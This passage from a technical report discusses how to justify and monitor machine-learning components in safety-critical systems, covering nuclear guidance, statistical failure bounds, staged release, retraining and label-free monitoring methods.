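Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, but doesn't conclude that nuclear operators must avoid AI. It recommends that they justify the whole system, including the people who run it. They can argue that the system tolerates the component's failures, that other parts prevent those failures from doing harm, or that using AI removes a greater risk than it adds. One system may need all three arguments, for different hazards.

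The simplest way to tolerate failures is to limit the outputs to a safe range. Suppose a learned model adjusts the flow of cooling water, and engineers have shown by conventional analysis that any flow between 40 and 60 litres a second is safe. If a mechanical stop on the valve keeps the flow within that range, the engineers can show that the flow is safe without knowing the model's failure probability. If the model controls several valves, they have to show that every combination of settings is safe. They also have to show that the model is worth having, because, as Adelard remarks, a random number generator within the same limits would be just as safe.

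When some outputs are dangerous, the system needs a monitor to catch them. Adelard distinguishes between monitors of the surroundings and inputs, of the model's internal state, and of its outputs. A snow sensor on the shuttle checks the surroundings. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, checks both the surroundings and the vehicle's behaviour. Monitors of the internal state are the weakest, since they usually depend on the model they check. Tighter limits make monitoring easier but reduce the benefit of using AI.

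A monitor also needs something to hand control to. Conventional programs can seldom do the tasks people give to AI, so control usually passes to a person. Adelard warns that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if they can notice the problem and act in time. For example, a safety driver has to realise that the car is about to hit someone while there is still room to stop. Years of good performance make this harder, because people stop watching a machine that is almost always right.

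People can check the output of some systems before acting on it. If a model proposes designs for a pipe support and ordinary engineering software can verify each one, the model may be useful even if 90 per cent of its designs are wrong. Its failure rate then determines how much computing time the engineers waste, and the safety of the support depends on the verification.

The argument from a greater risk applies, for example, when a robot replaces a worker who would be exposed to radiation. British nuclear law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they would compare the harm the robot could do with the harm it prevents. To do this, they would need to estimate, or at least put an upper bound on, the rate of each robot failure that nothing else in the system would stop.

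### Where regulators require numbers

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to the usual calculation of failure probability for conventional protection software. The tests must match the mix of demands in operation, be independent of each other, and include a reliable check for failures. There must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. Testers ran the Sizewell B shutdown system through 5,000 simulated demands to support its limit of one failure per thousand demands. With no failures, 5,000 demands give a 99 per cent upper confidence bound of about 0.92 failures per thousand demands.

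So far, British nuclear guidance on learned systems only sorts applications by risk. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates each application by the consequences of a failure and whether anyone would notice it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

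The ratings leave out how often failures happen because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine, for example for inputs unlike the training data. Such ratings are a sensible way to decide which applications to try first. But two systems with the same rating could differ a thousandfold in how often they fail, so deciding whether to use either one still requires a bound on its failure rate.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm caused by road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as when a car's detector works as designed but can't detect objects in fog. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to choose and defend their own acceptance criteria and a numerical validation target, such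 as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and quantify how much worse the model might do on new data. For medical devices, draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025 recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and separately for groups of patients, and describes plans for monitoring devices in use. Regulators in both fields want numbers for performance on the data a developer has, but the claim that those data resemble future use still rests largely on argument.

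### An acceptance rule with a safety margin

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a rule for turning test results into a decision. It has four steps:

1. The people responsible for the system set a limit, such as catching at least 98 per cent of fraudulent card payments.
2. Testers draw a random sample that contains each important group of cases in its real proportion.
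3. A computer draws 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and calculates the score for each. The middle 95 per cent of these scores form a confidence interval. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
4. The testers divide the distance from the average score to the limit by the distance from the average score to the lower end of the interval.

The result is a capability index, adapted from quality control in factories. A system with an index below 1 is unacceptable, one with an index of 1 is barely acceptable for non-critical uses, and one above 2 is excellent. Albertini and colleagues applied the rule to two commercial systems, one that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs and one that detects card fraud.

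| | Deck space | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 70% of images right | 98% of frauds caught |
| Test result | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) |
| 95% interval | 71.4–92.9% | 98.55–99.67% |
| Capability index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The rule is better than just comparing 83 per cent with 70. An index above 1 means that the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so the rule is another form of the familiar comparison of a bound with a limit.

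For the deck system, the verdict depends on how the testers calculate the interval. A system that was right on exactly 70 per cent of images would get 35 or more out of 42 about 3.8 per cent of the time, which is more than the 2.5 per cent that a two-sided 95 per cent interval leaves at each end. An exact calculation therefore puts the lower end at 68.6 per cent, below the limit. The index then falls to about 0.9, and the system changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Bootstrapping is unreliable with so few images, and an exact calculation is easy for a count of right and wrong answers.

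The fraud interval, by contrast, is almost three times as wide as 9,033 cases of fraud would normally give. An interval this wide would be expected from about 1,100 cases. The reason for the difference is unclear. With the narrower interval expected from 9,033 cases, the index would be between 5 and 6 instead of 1.98.

The categories are also misleading for comparing systems. In a factory, the index measures how much the products vary, and making more of them doesn't reduce that variation. Here it measures uncertainty about an average, which shrinks as the test grows. If the deck system had been right on 140 of 168 images, its success rate would be the same, but its index would be about twice as high and the system would count as excellent.

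A system can also meet a single limit and still fail in other ways. The fraud model flagged 10,365 legitimate payments, which made up more than half of its alarms. The rule allows a separate limit for false alarms, but the case study didn't set one. The deck system's errors came from images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the colour of the deck, so a foggy week could take it well below 70 per cent.

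Albertini and colleagues then presented the method to four practitioners, two of whom had supplied the cases. All four found the steps suitable and wanted to use the method, though one doubted that the index would add much when a system is far from its limit. Both systems are in use. The study didn't examine whether systems that pass the rule later meet their limits in operation, which would be the best test of it.

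### Earning wider use in stages

An operator can start with a few vehicles or customers and expand if nothing goes wrong, instead of deciding once. Bishop, Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini gave this practice a mathematical basis in 2021. An operator may be able to support a claim about the next few months long before they can support one about the system's whole life.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a shuttle's accident rate is too low to matter over the period in question. If that belief is wrong, the shuttle is dangerous to some unknown degree. Let q be the chance that such a dangerous shuttle would complete its first n trips without an accident. After n trips without one, the chance of an accident in the next m trips is:

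(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q^(m/n)) ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × q]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the highest chance of an accident in the next stage. That value lies in the middle, because a very dangerous shuttle would probably have had an accident already and a slightly dangerous one probably won't have one soon. The table shows this highest chance.

| Length of the next stage | Prior confidence of 90% | Prior confidence of 50% |
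|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the trips so far | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| As many trips as so far | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% | 40% |

Small steps are therefore much easier to justify than large ones. The calculation applies only if the software stays the same and the new trips resemble the old ones, so a summer of accident-free trips would not justify starting the next stage in snow.

No earlier trips support confidence in the first stage. With prior confidence of 90 per cent, the chance of an accident during that stage could be as high as 10 per cent. An operator can lower the risk with low speeds or a safety driver, but the record then applies to the shuttle with those protections, so removing them starts a new first stage.

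Staged release also raises an ethical problem. The operator may learn that the shuttle is dangerous because it has injured someone, and the people on the street did not agree to take part in the test. Small stages expose fewer people to that risk but can't remove it. Delaying release also puts people at risk if the shuttle would replace more dangerous drivers. For a failure that could kill thousands of people at once, staged release is a poor way to gather evidence, because even one failure during the first stage would be intolerable.

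Adelard proposes a different kind of staging for the nuclear industry. Operators would begin with applications such as predicting maintenance needs and move towards critical ones as they gain experience. This could teach operators and regulators how learned systems fail and which safeguards work. It would not show that the next system has a low failure rate, because that system would be a different model doing a different job.

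### When the use changes

Once a system is in use, its profile can become out of date even if the software doesn't change. A town may open a school on the shuttle's route, or the camera's lens may get scratched. Adelard points out that learned systems are more sensitive to such changes than conventional ones, because training favours situations common in the training data. Developers can make a model less sensitive by training it on a wider range of situations, but it may then be less accurate in the common ones.

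If only the mix of demands has changed, much of the old evidence remains useful. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to recalculate the bound for a system that passed all its tests. Suppose the tests cover several classes of demand, with nᵢ tests in class i, and the new share of that class in use is pᵢ. If qᵢ is the unknown failure probability in the class, the chance of passing every test is approximately:

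e^−(q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + …)

For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at least 0.05, so the sum in the brackets can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0. The overall failure probability is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, and the bound is the highest value this can take. It is highest if all the failures are in the class with the most use per test, since failures there add most to the total for a given chance of passing. Therefore:

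bound = 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ ÷ nᵢ

If the tests match the mix in use, pᵢ ÷ nᵢ is the same for every class and the formula becomes the rule of three. Otherwise, the result can be far worse. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class, which was expected to make up 0.2 per cent of use. The table shows the result if that class's true share is 10.2 per cent, with the extra use taken from the most common class.

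| Tests | Share of the rarest class | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, matching expected use | 0.2% | 0.0010 |
| The same 3,000 | 10.2% | 0.040 |
| 300 more in the rarest class | 10.2% | 0.0022 |
| 300 more in every class | 10.2% | 0.0010 |

The change in use makes the bound 40 times as high, because only six tests cover a tenth of the demands. The simple formula gives 0.051, as its approximation is too cautious when a class has so few tests. An older formula by Ehrenberger would give only 0.0021, which Bishop and Povyakalo show to be wrongly optimistic. Another 300 tests in the rarest class would have limited the increase to a factor of about 2.2, and 300 more in every class would have prevented it. An operator who isn't sure how people will use the system can therefore guard against such an increase with relatively few extra tests, by testing rare classes more heavily than their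 expected share.

An operator may know even less about future use, perhaps only that none of the five classes will make up more than half of it. Keeping the bound at 0.001 for any such mix requires 3.0 × 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or about 1,500, tests of each class. The total is about 7,500, two and a half times as many as for a known mix.

The method needs a complete list of classes. The system could fail every time in a class with no tests, so the bound must include that class's whole share of use, as it did with snow for the shuttle. The method also assumes that the system and the demands within each class stay the same. If the class is "pedestrian at night" and the shuttle moves to a town with no street lamps, the class's share of use may stay the same, but the old tests are no longer relevant.

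### When the model changes

Retraining breaks that assumption, so the operator has to measure the failure rates again. Adelard notes that even reordering the training data can significantly change the model. It advises operators to check, before they adopt a system, whether they can afford to revalidate it completely after each retraining. It considers models that keep learning in use impractical to justify in most cases, since nobody can predict what they will become.

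Some of the old records remain valid for a new version. The logs still show how often each kind of demand occurs, and the answers that experts worked out are still correct. For a detector that only labels images, engineers can run the new version on the stored images and count its errors. They must leave out any images they used to retrain it, which often include those the old version got wrong. For software that steers a car, a recorded journey is a valid test only up to the point where the new version would have acted differently.

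An assessor can apply the old version's success in operation to the new version only with a further assumption, such as that the new version is no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version met its limit and 90 per cent confident that the new one fails no more often. In the worst case, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version meets the limit. An assessor who needs 95 per cent confidence would have to test the new version.

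A direct comparison can support the assumption, but usually less strongly than it seems. Suppose the old detector misses 36 people in a set of stored encounters and the new one misses 30, with 18 people missed by both. The old version alone then misses 18 and the new version alone misses 12, and only these 30 people help to compare the two. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The new version may well be better, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The 12 people whom only the new version misses could also all be in wheelchairs.

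Regulators can agree in advance on how a developer will handle such changes. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the maker of a medical device can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. The maker must still run the tests and can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

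### Monitoring without the right answers

The best way to notice that a profile no longer holds is to keep measuring failures. This requires correct answers to compare the model's responses with, and these are often expensive or arrive late. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the inputs and the model's responses.

Many methods are designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data, for example by measuring how far an image lies from known ones in the model's internal representation. The system can then slow down or call a person. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors, because they learn what is normal from the same data as the model and so have the same gaps. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of failure, since a model that detects pedestrians may work correctly on its first snowy street and miss someone on an ordinary afternoon.

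*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses these detectors to estimate accuracy. The method first corrects the share of flagged inputs for the detector's own errors, as one would for a judge who makes mistakes. It then averages the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, weighted by their shares.

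Suppose a hospital's detector of unfamiliar scans flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar scans and 5 per cent of familiar ones. If it flags 13.5 per cent of this month's scans, the true share of unfamiliar scans is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 10 per cent. If the diagnostic model was right on 98 per cent of familiar scans and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones in earlier tests, the hospital can estimate, without anyone diagnosing the new scans, that the model's accuracy this month is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or 94.2 per cent.

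The method can also estimate the value of a safeguard. If doctors read every flagged scan, they handle 13.5 per cent of the scans. The remaining scans are nearly all familiar, so the model's error rate on them falls from 5.8 to about 2.4 per cent, provided the detector works equally well on scans the model gets right and scans it gets wrong. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assign a cost to each outcome so that a hospital can compare the errors avoided with the doctors' time. They demonstrate this on images of polyps, which are growths in the bowel.

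In simulated use with five data sets, the accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points, and were consistently better than the usual practice of assuming that test accuracy still holds. They are good enough to reveal a serious decline, but far too coarse to check a limit of 5 misses in 10,000 (0.05 percentage points).

The estimate can also miss a decline completely. The 60 per cent comes from the kinds of unfamiliar scan that the hospital has already tested. If a new scanner produces images on which the model is right only 20 per cent of the time, the calculation still gives 94.2 per cent, while the true figure is 90.2. If the detector doesn't flag the new images as unfamiliar, the estimate may rise.

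*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method intended to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. D3M trains the last layer of a model to represent a range of plausible versions instead of one. Nearly all of these versions agree on familiar inputs. As with retrained copies of a model, disagreement between them is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

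Before release, D3M takes many random sets of familiar inputs, say 100 patients each. For each set, it draws multiple versions of the main model and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with it. Suppose this rate is below 11 per cent in 95 per cent of the sets. If it reaches 15 per cent for 100 new patients, the monitor raises an alarm. Even when the patients haven't changed, about one set in twenty will cause an alarm, or two or three false alarms a year for a hospital that checks weekly.

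Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records, everyday photographs, images of lymph nodes, and hospital records used to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They report that it raised few false alarms when a change was harmless and detected harmful changes at rates competitive with other methods. D3M doesn't need the original training data after release, which matters when those data are confidential. Its versions differ only in the last layer and tended to agree too much, so the researchers had to add randomness to the versions' answers.

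The mathematical guarantee for D3M depends on assumptions about the kind of change, chiefly that a decline in performance makes the versions disagree. They won't disagree if they all make the same mistake. A set of 100 patients may also be too small to reveal a rare failure. If the model starts to fail in a situation that affects one patient in 10,000, about 99 sets out of 100 will not include such a patient.

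Methods that monitor only inputs and outputs can't detect some declines in performance. Suppose the billing company shortens the grace period for late fees from 14 days to 10 but forgets to update the document that the service uses. Customers ask the same questions and the service gives the same answers, so these methods raise no alarm, even though many of the answers are now wrong.

An operator therefore still needs to check a random sample of recent cases against correct answers. The hospital gets these answers anyway, because it knows after 14 days which patients survived, so D3M can warn it at most two weeks earlier. For the billing service, an expert would have to check a sample of conversations against the current policy every month. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would again support the limit of 2.5 per cent. If a wrong late fee affected one conversation in ten,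 a sample of that size would almost certainly include it.
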